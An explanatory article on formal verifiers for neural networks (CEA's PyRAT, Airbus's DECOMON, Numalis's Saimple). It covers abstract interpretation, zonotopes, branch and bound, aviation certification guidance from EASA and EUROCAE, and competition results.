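# Neural network verifiers built for certification: PyRAT, DECOMON and Saimple

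## What a neural network verifier proves and what aviation certification asks for

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove or refute a statement about a neural network for every input in a given region. The statement might be that a collision-avoidance network always advises a right turn when another aircraft approaches from the left, or that slight changes to a photograph never change the label an image classifier gives it. An ordinary test runs the network on a single input, whereas a verifier analyses the whole region at once, so its proof also covers inputs that nobody thought to test.

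Most verifiers come out of university research. PyRAT, DECOMON and Saimple were made by the French public research body CEA, the aircraft manufacturer Airbus and the software company Numalis, which want the tools' proofs to count as evidence when an authority decides whether a system containing a neural network is safe enough to use. The central authority for civil aviation in the European Union is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). How useful a proof is as evidence there depends on exactly what the verifier has proved and what the certification rules require an applicant to show.

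### Networks and their properties

For verification, a neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns another list. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) describes it as a graph in which each node performs one small operation. For example, one node might compute 2x + 1 and a second might replace any negative result with zero, so that the graph computes max(0, 2x + 1). An input of 3 gives 7, and an input of −2 gives 0. The first operation is affine, meaning that it only multiplies by constants and adds constants. The second, max(0, x), is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), one of the most common activation functions. Activation functions are non-linear, and without them a stack of affine operations would be equivalent to a single affine operation. Real networks arrange many such nodes in layers, and in a feedforward network the numbers pass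 from layer to layer without looping back. Training adjusts the constants until the outputs fit a set of examples.

As long as every ReLU in a feedforward network stays in one state, either passing its input on or outputting zero, the whole network is an affine function and is easy to analyse. But a network with 300 ReLU nodes has 2³⁰⁰ conceivable combinations of states, or roughly 10⁹⁰. Most of them never occur, but finding the ones that do quickly becomes impractical as networks grow.

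With ordinary software one can sometimes prove that a program computes exactly the mathematical function its author had in mind. Albarghouthi considers this unrealistic for most neural networks, since nobody can write down mathematically what it means to recognise a cat, and that is why people train a network for the job in the first place. Verification therefore settles for properties. A property is a pair of constraints: if the input lies in this region, the output must lie in that one. Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2025), in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*, express this with sets. For a network N, an input set X and an output set Y, the property holds if and only if

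N(X) ⊆ Y,

where N(X) is the set of all outputs that the network produces from inputs in X.

One example comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its designers experimented with neural networks. The input region contains every situation in which the intruding aircraft is at least 55,947.691 feet away and flies at no more than 60 feet per second, while the drone flies at 1,145 feet per second or faster. The network's score for the advisory "clear of conflict" must be at most 1,500 in all of these situations. Each input is a physical quantity, so an engineer can judge whether the region is the right one.

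Image properties can't be specified this way, because no list of pixel ranges amounts to "there is a pedestrian in the picture", so researchers mostly verify local robustness. A network is locally robust at an input x₀, for a margin ε, if every x′ that differs from x₀ by at most ε in each coordinate receives the same top-scoring class as x₀. If the network predicts a quantity instead of a class, the prediction must stay within a set limit of its value at x₀. A locally robust network can still be wrong, for example if it classifies a picture of a stop sign, and every image within ε of it, as a speed limit sign. EASA uses "robustness" for behaviour under adverse inputs, and calls a bounded change of output under small changes to ordinary inputs "stability".

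### Why testing leaves gaps

A region such as "every distance above 55,947.691 feet" contains infinitely many points, and a test visits one of them. Adding tests helps less than one might hope, because nothing forces a network to behave between two test points as it does on them. Three ReLU nodes are enough to show this. The network

y = 1000 × [ReLU(x − 0.501) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.505) + ReLU(x − 0.509)]

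outputs 0 everywhere except between 0.501 and 0.509, where the output climbs to 4 and falls back. A tester who tries every hundredth from 0 to 1 sees 101 zeros.

The usual 32-bit number format has about two billion values between −1 and 1, so a network with a single input in that range could be tested on all of them. With five such inputs there are more than 10⁴⁶ combinations, which is too many to test. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) concludes that statistical testing alone cannot satisfy EASA's objectives, since no finite test set certifies correctness across a complete input space. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues instead check a simplified collision-avoidance network at every point of a fixed grid and store corrections for the points where it errs. The resulting guarantee holds only at the grid points. Earlier work on the same idea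 used a verifier on whole boxes of inputs, and so also covered the continuous space between the points.

### The possible verdicts

PyRAT can return four verdicts, according to Lemesle and colleagues, and these also work well for describing the results of other verifiers. "True" means that the verifier has proved the property. "False" comes with a counterexample, an input from the region whose output breaks the constraint. "Unknown" means that the analysis finished without proving the property or finding a counterexample, and "timeout" means that it ran out of time. These last two verdicts are not evidence of either a fault or safety.

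Anyone can check a "false" verdict by running the network on the counterexample. A "true" verdict can't be checked this way, so whoever accepts it has to trust the verifier, which is why soundness matters so much. A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given unlimited time, it always returns "true" or "false" and never "unknown". Neither property is worth much alone, because a program that always returns "unknown" is sound and one that always returns "true" is complete. For certification, unsoundness is much worse than incompleteness, since an "unknown" takes up engineers' time, whereas a wrong "true" can put a faulty network into service on the basis of an invalid proof.

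A claim of soundness should also specify the arithmetic it covers. The definitions above treat a network as a function on real numbers, but the computers that run the verifier and the network round nearly every result. Lemesle and colleagues claim soundness (their word is "correct") for real-number arithmetic. In its sound mode, PyRAT rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up so that the exact value stays between them. The network aboard an aircraft also rounds its results, so a theorem about real numbers does not automatically apply to it.

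Complete verification of a network whose only activation function is ReLU is an NP-complete problem, so no known algorithm solves all cases in a time that grows moderately with the size of the network. Albarghouthi's book divides verification methods into two families. Constraint-based methods, which are complete, translate the network and the property into logical or arithmetic constraints and use a solver to search for a solution. The early ones coped only with small networks. Abstraction-based methods compute an approximation that errs on the safe side. They are faster but sometimes return "unknown". PyRAT belongs to the second family, but Lemesle and colleagues claim that it is complete for ReLU networks when it also uses branch and bound, which splits an undecided problem into smaller ones and analyses each separately. The claim assumes unlimited time, which no practical analysis has.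 Christensen and colleagues cite a comparison of several methods on air-to-air collision avoidance, which found no existing tool that was both complete and able to scale.

### Abstract interpretation on a small network

PyRAT and Saimple are based on abstract interpretation, a theory first developed for conventional programs, which computes a set certain to contain every output a program can produce. DECOMON uses the closely related linear relaxation, which bounds the output above and below by linear functions of the input. Applying abstract interpretation to a network requires choosing an abstract domain, the kind of set used to approximate the true set of values. Each operation in the network then needs a rule that turns a set containing all its possible inputs into a set containing all its possible outputs. The verifier starts from the input region and applies the rules layer by layer.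 Because no rule loses a possible value, the final set contains N(X). If the final set lies inside Y, so does N(X).

The simplest abstract domain is the box, which keeps one interval for each quantity. The rules are short:

- To add two intervals, add their lower ends and add their upper ends: [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d].
- To change the sign, swap the ends: −[a, b] = [−b, −a].
- To apply a ReLU, apply it to both ends: ReLU([a, b]) = [max(0, a), max(0, b)]. This works because the function never decreases.

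A small example network has one input x between −1 and 1, two hidden nodes h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x), and the output y = h₁ + h₂. When x is positive, h₁ equals x and h₂ is zero; when x is negative, h₁ is zero and h₂ equals −x. The network therefore computes the absolute value of x, and y ranges over [0, 1]. A box analysis bounds each hidden node separately, so it gives y the wider range [0, 2].

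| Quantity | True range | Range from boxes |
|---|---|---|
| x | [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] |
| −x | [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] |
| h₁ = ReLU(x) | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| h₂ = ReLU(−x) | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| y = h₁ + h₂ | [0, 1] | [0, 2] |

The property "y is at most 1.5" is true with room to spare, but the computed interval [0, 2] extends beyond 1.5, so a verifier that uses only boxes has to answer "unknown". It can prove the weaker property "y is at most 2". It can also refute "y is at least 3", because the whole interval lies below 3 and any input is therefore a counterexample. The property "y is at most 0.5" is false, but the interval can't be used to show this because it contains both permitted and forbidden values. Running the network on x = 1 gives a counterexample. For this reason, PyRAT tests the network on random points and on inputs from adversarial attacks, which search for bad outputs, before it starts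 the set computation.

Every row of the table except the last is exact. For y to equal 2, both hidden nodes would have to equal 1, which requires x to be 1 and −1 at the same time. The box stores only the range of each quantity, not how the quantities vary together, so it can't be used to rule out y = 2. Lemesle and colleagues show the same defect in a smaller case. For x in [−1, 1], interval arithmetic gives x − x the range [−2, 2], although the answer is always zero.

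In a layered network, each node mixes many quantities that depend on the same inputs, so this kind of loss occurs throughout and tends to grow with depth. Box analysis is fast because it takes only about two computations for each one in the network, one for the lower bound and one for the upper. More precise domains, such as the zonotopes in PyRAT, track some of the dependencies but need more computing time.

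### From DO-178C to learning assurance

Aviation authorities judge airborne software largely by its development process. The governing standard is DO-178C. Its European equivalent is ED-12C, according to *ED-12C Aviation Software Standards* from EUROCAE, the European body that writes standards for aviation equipment. Developers who follow the standard write requirements, refine them into a design and then into code, and trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it and the tests that check it. The amount of evidence they must provide depends on the software's assurance level, which ranges from E, where a failure would have no effect on safety, to A, where it could be catastrophic.

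A trained network does not fit this scheme well. The code that runs it is short, mostly multiplication and addition, and an engineer can easily follow it. But the network's behaviour depends on thousands or millions of constants that a training algorithm derived from data, and no one can trace any single constant to a requirement. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) describe a gap in the current certification approach. Christensen and colleagues see a further mismatch between machine learning, which proceeds by repeated trial on data, and standards such as DO-178C, which expect documented phases completed in sequence. They report that conventional processes have proved workable up to level C for a few applications, including a network that classifies runway signs, but that standard verification and validation are not enough above that level.

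EASA's answer is learning assurance, its term for the planned activities that show a trained model meets its requirements. Its first concept paper with guidance on machine learning, published in December 2021, is built around what EASA calls a W-shaped process. The name adapts the V-model, the usual diagram of how engineers develop a safety-critical system. The left arm of the V goes down from system requirements through design to code, and the right arm goes up from tests of single parts to tests of the whole system. Each level of testing sits opposite the requirements it checks.

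For a system that learns, EASA adds the learning steps to the middle of the V, which turns it into a W. Developers first write the requirements for the part of the system that contains the network, including its operational design domain (ODD), which defines the network's intended operating conditions as input ranges. They then collect and prepare data that represent those conditions, choose an architecture and a training method, train the model and verify the result. In the second half of the W, they convert the trained model into the form that will run on the aircraft's computer and verify it again before they integrate it and check the requirements of the whole. The second verification is needed because conversion can alter the numbers, so evidence about the trained model may no longer hold for the one that flies.

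Several objectives in this process suit a verifier. As Christensen and colleagues summarise them, applicants have to provide quantified bounds on generalisation (how well the model performs on data it has not seen), verification against requirements, and evidence that the model behaves stably and robustly across the entire ODD, including edge and corner cases. Covering the entire ODD is hard with tests and better suited to a proof over a region of inputs. The fit still depends on the property. A proof over a full range of speeds and distances covers every combination in that range, but local robustness proofs around ten thousand test images cover only inputs close to those images. EASA also wants much that no verifier can provide, such as evidence that the training data represent real operations. Christensen and colleagues cite a systematic literature review that similarly concludes that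 formal verification, monitoring during operation and constraints on the system's architecture each address only part of the certification objectives.

### The standard and the rules in late 2026

The concept papers are guidance. Two further projects are meant to produce an industry standard and binding rules, but neither had finished as of autumn 2026.

EUROCAE and SAE International, a US-based standards body, are writing the standard together, EUROCAE as ED-324 and SAE as ARP6983. Their joint committee, called WG-114 at EUROCAE and G-34 at SAE, dates from 2019 and has published a taxonomy and a statement of concerns about the existing standards. It completed the seventh draft of the standard at a meeting in Brussels in the summer of 2025, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EUROCAE, SAE finalize draft standards for AI-based aeronautical products' development and certification*. EUROCAE's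 *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments from 1 August until mid-September that year.

The target publication date for ED-324 has moved more than once. An earlier EUROCAE page gave 31 December 2025, and the committee's August 2025 slides gave June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the document as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. The title has also changed, from a "process standard" for products "implementing AI" in the 2025 draft to "development and assurance considerations" for systems and equipment "implemented with Machine Learning". The new title is narrower in subject and milder in tone. Companion reports on use cases and on reinforcement learning, and a volume of supporting information, have a target of 30 June 2027.

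EASA is developing its AI rules under rulemaking task RMT.0742. The task's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, tie it to the requirements for high-risk AI systems in the European Union's AI Act. EASA published its first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It contains general specifications on AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and add this general framework to the rules for individual areas of aviation. EASA had not published it by 10 September 2026. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported that public comments on the first proposal had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses.

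The guidance has meanwhile advanced faster than the rules. Issue 2 of the concept paper came out in March 2024. EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The new issue extends the framework to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", where the human user may be remote or absent. An applicant who wants to use a neural network in an aircraft in late 2026 therefore works with DO-178C, a draft standard, a proposed rule and a concept paper.

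A verifier is also software and can have bugs, so certification raises the question of whether the verifier itself can be trusted. Tool qualification, which the standard DO-330 covers in aviation, is the process of showing that people can rely on a software tool when its output replaces or reduces other checks. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) applied the same principle to AI-based tools. It said that qualification may be unnecessary if someone independently verifies everything a tool produces, but that a tool needs qualification to a level that matches the risk if a safety-related activity relies on its output unchecked. By this principle, a verifier needs qualification if its "true" result replaces a test campaign.

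### The three verifiers

PyRAT, short for Python Reachability Assessment Tool, has been under development at CEA since 2019. Lemesle and colleagues say it is meant to simplify the validation of neural networks, and CEA-List's *PyRAT wins formal verification competition* adds that industry needs mathematical proof of how an AI works before deploying it. The tool is closed source under CEA's own licence, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), the report on an annual contest between verifiers. DECOMON is an open-source library from Airbus that computes upper and lower bounds on a network's predictions when its inputs vary. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists it under the permissive MIT licence, with a creation date of around 2020. Airbus' *Decomon* documentation says the developers hope "to promote the formal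 certification of neural networks into safety critical systems". Saimple is a commercial product of Numalis, a Montpellier company founded in 2015 by Matthieu Martel and Arnault Ioualalen, according to Zonebourse's *Matthieu Martel*. The product page gives no launch date for Saimple. Customers use it as an online service or install it on their own machines, and Numalis' *Saimple, Static Analyzer for AI Validation* links it to ISO/IEC 24029, a series of international standards on assessing the robustness of neural networks. Numalis is the most direct of the three developers about certification. Its *Neural network validation* recommends formal proof as a way to "tackle examiner objections" and offers to generate the documentation required by a customer's quality process.

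## PyRAT, CEA's verifier

PyRAT grew out of work for Technip Energies, an energy engineering company that wanted assurance that neural networks in critical systems would do their job and cope with imprecise sensor data. The tool is developed by CEA-List, a CEA institute. According to CEA-List's *Reliable neural network AIs, guaranteed*, its researchers adapted the principle behind Frama-C, their analyser for C programs, to Python, the language most people use to build networks. The fullest public description of PyRAT is the paper by Lemesle and colleagues, revised in September 2025.

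### From two files to a verdict

PyRAT analyses a network against a property. It reads networks mainly in ONNX, an open file format that records a network's operations and constants, and has more limited support for Keras, TensorFlow and PyTorch models. Users usually write the property in VNN-LIB, a text format for constraints on numbered inputs and outputs, but PyRAT also has its own text format and Python interface. For example, a property might require output y₀ to be at least 3 whenever input x₀ is between 1 and 5 and input x₁ is between 3 and 10. The condition on the outputs can join several inequalities with "and", "or" and "not".

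By the convention of VNN-COMP, the annual competition between verifiers, a VNN-LIB file describes a violation of the property, so a verifier proves the property by showing that no input satisfies the file. Newcomers can mistakenly describe the desired behaviour instead, in which case the verifier tries to show that no input produces that behaviour.

PyRAT translates the network into an internal form and simplifies it. It removes redundant rearrangements of the data, merges a matrix multiplication with the addition that follows it, and drops a final softmax (an operation that turns scores into probabilities) where the property does not need it. It also rewrites max-pooling layers, which keep the largest value in a group and are hard to approximate well. An earlier tool, DNNV, replaced the maximum of two numbers with three ReLUs:

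max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b).

PyRAT needs only one:

max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b.

Fewer ReLUs mean fewer approximations later. Lemesle and colleagues describe all these rewrites as conservative, meaning they do not change the network's result with respect to the property. PyRAT's proof is about the rewritten network, so a "true" verdict for the original model relies on the rewrites being conservative. Counterexamples found by testing do not rely on this, because PyRAT runs its tests on the original model.

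If one of these tests finds a counterexample, PyRAT stops. Otherwise, it converts the input region into one or more abstract domains and carries them through the network's operations in order. It always uses boxes, which need little computation, and usually adds a more precise domain. Since both domains' sets contain every true value, PyRAT can keep just their overlap.

PyRAT finally compares the computed output set with the permitted region. If the set is wholly inside, PyRAT returns "true". If it is wholly outside, PyRAT picks any input from the input region as the counterexample. Otherwise it returns "unknown", unless the user has asked it to divide the problem and continue.

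### Zonotopes

Boxes failed on the small network that computes the absolute value of x because they did not record that both hidden nodes depend on the same x. A zonotope records such dependencies. It describes each quantity xᵢ as a weighted sum of shared noise symbols, which are unknown numbers between −1 and 1:

xᵢ = αᵢ₁e₁ + αᵢ₂e₂ + … + αᵢₘeₘ + βᵢ, with every eⱼ in [−1, 1].

The constant βᵢ is the centre and the weights αᵢⱼ are the generators. Two quantities that contain the same noise symbol vary together. An input between l and u becomes

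(u − l)/2 · e + (u + l)/2,

with a new symbol e for each input. To recover an interval from a zonotope, one adds up the absolute values of the generators and goes that far to either side of the centre.

Affine operations lose no precision. To add two quantities, PyRAT adds their centres and, symbol by symbol, their generators. To multiply a quantity by a constant, it multiplies the centre and every generator by that constant. The expression x − x therefore gives exactly zero, where interval arithmetic gave [−2, 2].

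A ReLU is harder because of its bend at zero. If the incoming range [l, u] lies entirely above zero, the ReLU passes the zonotope on unchanged, and if it lies entirely below, the output is zero. A ReLU whose range includes values on both sides is unstable, and PyRAT replaces it with

y = a·x + b/2 + (b/2)·e, where a = u/(u − l) and b = −ul/(u − l),

and e is one new noise symbol. The rule encloses the ReLU between two parallel lines of slope a. The upper line, ax + b, joins the ReLU's values at the two ends of the range, and the lower one, ax, passes through the origin. As e moves from −1 to 1, y moves from the lower line to the upper.

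In the absolute-value network, x lies in [−1, 1] and can itself serve as a noise symbol. Both ReLUs are unstable, and for both of them a and b equal 0.5. The rule gives

h₁ = 0.5x + 0.25 + 0.25e₁

h₂ = −0.5x + 0.25 + 0.25e₂

and the output is their sum:

y = 0.5 + 0.25e₁ + 0.25e₂.

The terms in x cancel, so y lies in [0, 1], which is its true range. This proves that y is at most 1.5, whereas the analysis with boxes returned "unknown".

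Boxes are sometimes tighter than zonotopes, though. The zonotope formula for h₁, taken alone, allows values from −0.5 to 1, even though a ReLU never outputs a negative number. The box for h₁ is exactly [0, 1]. Running both domains and intersecting them keeps the tighter bounds from each.

The extra precision takes more time to compute. The work on a zonotope grows at least in proportion to the number of quantities times the number of noise symbols, and each unstable ReLU adds a symbol. A sigmoid, an S-shaped activation function, always adds one because it is curved everywhere. On large networks, PyRAT can merge symbols to keep their number below a limit. Merging loses precision because it enlarges the set, but the set still contains every value the network can produce.

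### Comparing outputs with an extra layer

Many properties compare outputs with each other. Local robustness of a classifier, for instance, requires the score of one class to stay above all the others. Lemesle and colleagues give an example with the property y₀ ≤ y₁ and these zonotopes for the two outputs:

y₀ = 3e₀ + 2e₁ − 2

y₁ = e₀ + 2e₁

As separate intervals, y₀ lies in [−7, 3] and y₁ in [−3, 3]. The intervals overlap, so they can't settle which output is larger. But the difference is

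y₀ − y₁ = 2e₀ − 2,

which lies in [−4, 0]. It is never positive, and this proves the property. The symbol e₁ affected both outputs equally and dropped out.

PyRAT automates the step by adding a final matrix multiplication to the network to compute the differences, then restating the property in terms of them. The extra layer is affine, so it introduces no approximation. It would not help with boxes alone, because they don't preserve the relation between y₀ and y₁ that the layer needs.

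### Constrained zonotopes and their bounds

The two parallel lines around an unstable ReLU leave room for impossible values, such as the negative ones for h₁. Constrained zonotopes cut some of this room away. For every unstable ReLU, PyRAT keeps the same formula for the output y and adds two linear constraints, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x, which any ReLU satisfies. The parallelogram between the lines shrinks to a triangle. Written in noise symbols, each constraint k has the form

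Aₖ₁e₁ + … + Aₖₘeₘ + cₖ ≥ 0,

and all the quantities in the zonotope share the same list of constraints.

Adding up the generators no longer gives the tightest range for a quantity, since some combinations of noise symbols violate a constraint. The lower bound is the minimum of α₁e₁ + … + αₘeₘ + β over the combinations that remain. The usual approach to this standard optimisation problem is to use a solver, but Lemesle and colleagues decided against it because solvers scale poorly with the number of constraints and are often unsound with respect to real arithmetic. If a solver returned a minimum slightly above the true one, the verifier could report a false property as proved.

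PyRAT instead uses the Lagrangian dual. It assigns each constraint a multiplier λₖ, which can be any number that is not negative, and subtracts λₖ times the constraint's left-hand side from the quantity to be minimised. At every permitted point the left-hand side is zero or more, so the subtraction can only lower the value. The minimum of the new expression is therefore a safe lower bound on the old one. With the constraints folded into the expression, the noise symbols are free again, and a direct formula gives the minimum:

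lower bound = β − Σₖ λₖcₖ − Σⱼ |αⱼ − Σₖ λₖAₖⱼ|.

The node h₁ = 0.5x + 0.25e₁ + 0.25, with the single constraint h₁ ≥ 0, shows how the bound depends on the multiplier. The true minimum is 0. A multiplier of 0 ignores the constraint and gives the old bound, −0.5. A multiplier of 0.5 gives −0.25, and 1 gives exactly 0. A multiplier of 2 overshoots and gives −1. All four bounds are valid, though some are of little use.

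For a linear problem like this one, the best multipliers give the exact minimum. PyRAT searches for them by gradient ascent, with the same algorithms people use to train networks. It can stop the search at any moment, and a poor search can only make the bound looser. Only the last evaluation of the formula has to be correct, which is much less to trust than an entire solver. Upper bounds work the same way with the signs reversed.

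### Hybrid zonotopes

One of PyRAT's domains, the hybrid zonotope, uses an outside solver. Hybrid zonotopes add binary noise symbols, each either −1 or 1, to the continuous ones. Each setting of the binary symbols selects one constrained zonotope, so a hybrid zonotope with p binary symbols is a union of 2ᵖ constrained zonotopes. It can represent a ReLU exactly, with one piece for each side of the bend, and can therefore represent a whole ReLU network exactly. The description stays compact because a layer of d ReLUs adds only 4d continuous symbols, d binary symbols and 3d constraints.

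The difficulty returns when PyRAT needs the bounds of the output, because it must solve a mixed-integer linear programme to find them. This is an optimisation problem in which some variables can take only integer values, and it can become very slow to solve as it grows. Lemesle and colleagues used the commercial solver Gurobi for this in their experiments. They object that many solvers are unsound for real arithmetic, and that objection applies here too, so a proof by hybrid zonotopes depends on Gurobi as well as on PyRAT. Anyone who submits PyRAT's results as evidence would need to record which domain produced them.

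### Branch and bound

Branch and bound can settle an "unknown" because PyRAT's approximations are tighter on smaller parts of a problem.

The simplest way to get smaller parts is to divide the input region. PyRAT keeps a list of undecided boxes, starting with the whole region, and checks them one at a time. If it finds a counterexample in a box, the property is false and PyRAT stops. If it proves the property for a box, it discards the box. If the result is "unknown", it cuts the box into equal parts along one input and adds them to the list. Once the list is empty, the property holds everywhere, because the boxes together cover the region. On the absolute-value network, one cut at zero is enough even without zonotopes. For x in [0, 1], h₂ is zero and h₁ lies in [0, 1], so y lies in [0, 1], and by symmetry the same bound holds for the other half.

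The choice of which input to cut matters a lot. PyRAT estimates each input's influence by multiplying the width of its interval by the strength of its link to the outputs, which the zonotope already contains. Even so, the method suits only networks with few inputs, because halving each additional input doubles the number of boxes. Halving each of five inputs once produces 32 boxes, and a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs.

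For larger inputs, PyRAT splits on the ReLUs. It picks an unstable ReLU and analyses the network twice, once assuming the ReLU's input is negative and once assuming it is positive. In both cases the ReLU is affine and needs no approximation. With constrained zonotopes, PyRAT also adds the assumption as a constraint. A ReLU deep in the network depends on many inputs, so a single split can restrict all of them at once. PyRAT ranks the unstable ReLUs by how much splitting would shrink each one's approximation and how strongly each one affects the output. This ranking is quick to compute but ignores how fixing one ReLU affects others, and PyRAT's developers list better rankings among their future work.

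The claim that PyRAT is complete rests on division on ReLUs. A network with n ReLUs has at most 2ⁿ combinations of states, so the divisions must end. Each remaining part is then an affine function under linear constraints, which the domains represent exactly, and the answer is either "true" or "false". The argument covers only networks whose non-linear operations are ReLUs or can be rewritten as ReLUs, since a sigmoid stays curved however often its range is divided. It also assumes exact arithmetic. In floating-point arithmetic, a property that holds with no margin could remain undecided, because PyRAT's rounding-safe mode widens every bound slightly.

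### Which method works on which network

Lemesle and colleagues compared the methods on a single thread of a laptop-class processor. Their smallest case, from Technip Energies, is a network that detects failures in the mooring lines that hold an offshore platform in place. It has seven inputs, five outputs and three hidden layers of 25 neurons each. The four properties cover such large input regions that 60% to 100% of the ReLUs are unstable.

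A single analysis with zonotopes or constrained zonotopes decided none of the four, but both domains proved them all once PyRAT divided the problem. Zonotopes with division on inputs needed 14,124 analyses and 95 seconds. Constrained zonotopes with division on ReLUs needed only 2,300 analyses but took the same time, since each one requires about five times as much computation. Hybrid zonotopes proved all four without any division, in 6.3 seconds.

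The other three cases come from VNN-COMP. The LinearizeNN networks have four inputs, and the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks have five. The CIFAR-100 case has an image classifier with 2.5 million parameters and one local robustness property for each of 100 images. The table shows how many properties each method proved or disproved.

| Method | Mooring lines (4) | LinearizeNN (60) | ACAS Xu (186) | CIFAR-100 (100) |
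|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zonotopes, undivided | 0 | 3 | 17 | 12 |
| Constrained zonotopes, undivided | 0 | 10 | 55 | 20 |
| Zonotopes, dividing inputs | 4 | 60 | 178 | not reported |
| Constrained zonotopes, dividing inputs | 4 | 60 | 185 | 20 |
| Constrained zonotopes, dividing ReLUs | 4 | 19 | 125 | 44 |
| Hybrid zonotopes | 4 | 11 | 36 | all timed out |

Hybrid zonotopes were the fastest method on the mooring-line network, but they fall far behind when there are more unstable ReLUs because the solver runs out of time. On ACAS Xu, constrained zonotopes with division on inputs decided all but one of the 186 properties in 49 minutes. On the image classifier, the same method added no decisions to those from a single analysis, and division on ReLUs did best. Only 32 of its 44 decisions were proofs, and the other 12 were counterexamples from the initial attacks. PyRAT ran this last case on a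 graphics processor (GPU), where its rounding-safe mode is not available.

PyRAT is thus at its strongest on networks with a handful of physical inputs, where meaningful input regions are also easiest to write down.

### Competition results

VNN-COMP provides an independent check on these strengths. The organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost, with settings that each team supplies. A correct answer earns 10 points, an incorrect one loses 150, and "unknown" or "timeout" scores nothing. The organisers then scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100.

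CEA-List's *PyRAT's successful performance in a formal verification competition* reports that PyRAT came third in 2023 and second in 2024. In the 2024 results, Lemesle and colleagues counted about 500 more timeouts for PyRAT than for the winner, α,β-CROWN, a verifier from a group of mostly American universities. About 400 of these extra timeouts were on properties that were true. The researchers attributed the gap to large input spaces and to weaknesses in how PyRAT splits on ReLUs.

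*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* ranks PyRAT third of seven entrants, behind α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. In the most recent contest, in July 2026, PyRAT came third of thirteen in the main track, with 1,813.6 points to the winner's 2,344.0, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. This is 77% of the winning score, compared with 78% the year before, so PyRAT has roughly kept pace with α,β-CROWN.

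The 2026 results follow the pattern of CEA's own experiments. PyRAT decided all 186 ACAS Xu properties, each within the limit of 116 seconds, but only 119 of 200 on CIFAR-100, where α,β-CROWN decided 160. PyRAT can also do poorly when there are few inputs. On a benchmark about the stability of neural controllers, which has six inputs, it found eight counterexamples and proved no properties, while the two leading tools decided all 80.

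PyRAT also came third in the extended track, which contained four benchmarks written only in VNN-LIB 2.0. This new version of the format can express properties that involve several networks, or several runs of the same network. For example, checking whether an output always rises when one input rises requires comparing two runs. PyRAT's developers added support for VNN-LIB 2.0 in 2026 and say that zonotopes, which track relations between quantities, make such comparisons possible.

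For certification, the number of incorrect results matters more than the rank. PyRAT had none in the main track in 2025 or 2026. In 2026, eight of the thirteen tools had at least one, including the winner with one and NeuralSAT with 94. These counts cover both false proofs and invalid counterexamples. The organisers generally don't know the right answer in advance, so they mark a proof as wrong only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. No tool did so for any of PyRAT's 1,586 proofs in the main track of 2026, though some could still contain errors that no other tool could expose.

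Some benchmarks deal with this weakness by using problems whose answers are known. SAT ReLU, for example, encodes 100 logical formulas, half of them solvable, as networks. Other benchmarks use networks trained to have hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks are unlikely to find. Lemesle and colleagues report that PyRAT was one of two verifiers judged correct on a benchmark of this kind.

The competition does not always test PyRAT in the configuration a certification project would want. The team chose a machine without a GPU in 2025 and one with a GPU in 2026. The rounding-safe mode does not cover any proof computed on the GPU.

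A high score is also little evidence of how a tool was developed. Second place in 2026 went to Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University produced in two months with Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code. It outscored PyRAT, which had been in development for seven years, and like PyRAT it had no incorrect results. Aviation standards call for evidence about a tool's requirements, tests and change history, which the competition does not collect.

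### Uses outside aviation

Besides the mooring-line network, CEA-List names two industrial uses: checking the robustness of a system for Renault that inspects welds from images on a production line, and work with Airbus on collision avoidance for drones. It also advertises that PyRAT can verify that a network for reading road signs will still work in rain or low light. This goes further than the technical paper, which treats the formal description of image content as an open question and considers only small changes to given images. A proof about rain would need a mathematical model of how rain changes an image, and would apply to real rain only to the extent that the model is accurate.

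Image networks were the main challenge in Confiance.ai, a French programme on trustworthy AI in which CEA tried PyRAT on industrial cases. The images measured 224 by 224 pixels or more, with about 50 times as many pixels as those in CIFAR-100. PyRAT's developers had to add GPU support and reduce its memory use. They also trained the networks with a method based on abstract interpretation, which made them easier to verify. Lemesle and colleagues report that these networks reached 95% accuracy and that PyRAT proved local robustness for more than 90% of the test images. They do not say how small the permitted changes to the images were, so the second figure is hard to judge. Still, the result suggests that a project can expect far more proofs if it plans for verification before training than if it applies a verifier to a finished network.

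PyRAT also checks the local robustness of medical networks trained with privacy protections in TRUMPET, a European research project. CEA-List has combined PyRAT with PARTICUL to defend against patch attacks, in which someone places a specially designed patch of pixels next to an object to make the network misread the object. PARTICUL builds detectors for parts that recur in a set of images.

### CAISAR, licence and documentation

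CEA also offers PyRAT through CAISAR, an open-source platform that lets users run many verifiers from one place. The user writes the specification once, in a language called WhyML, and CAISAR passes the problem to the chosen tool. WhyML can express a wider range of properties than PyRAT accepts directly. The release described in *New release of CAISAR, a platform for characterizing AI safety and robustness* adds support for nnenum, a verifier from Stony Brook University, and for AIMOS, a CEA tool that tests networks but doesn't prove properties about them. It also adds support for the VNN-LIB format, so connecting another verifier that reads this format requires changing only two small files. CAISAR can also translate a network into a logical formula for general-purpose solvers.

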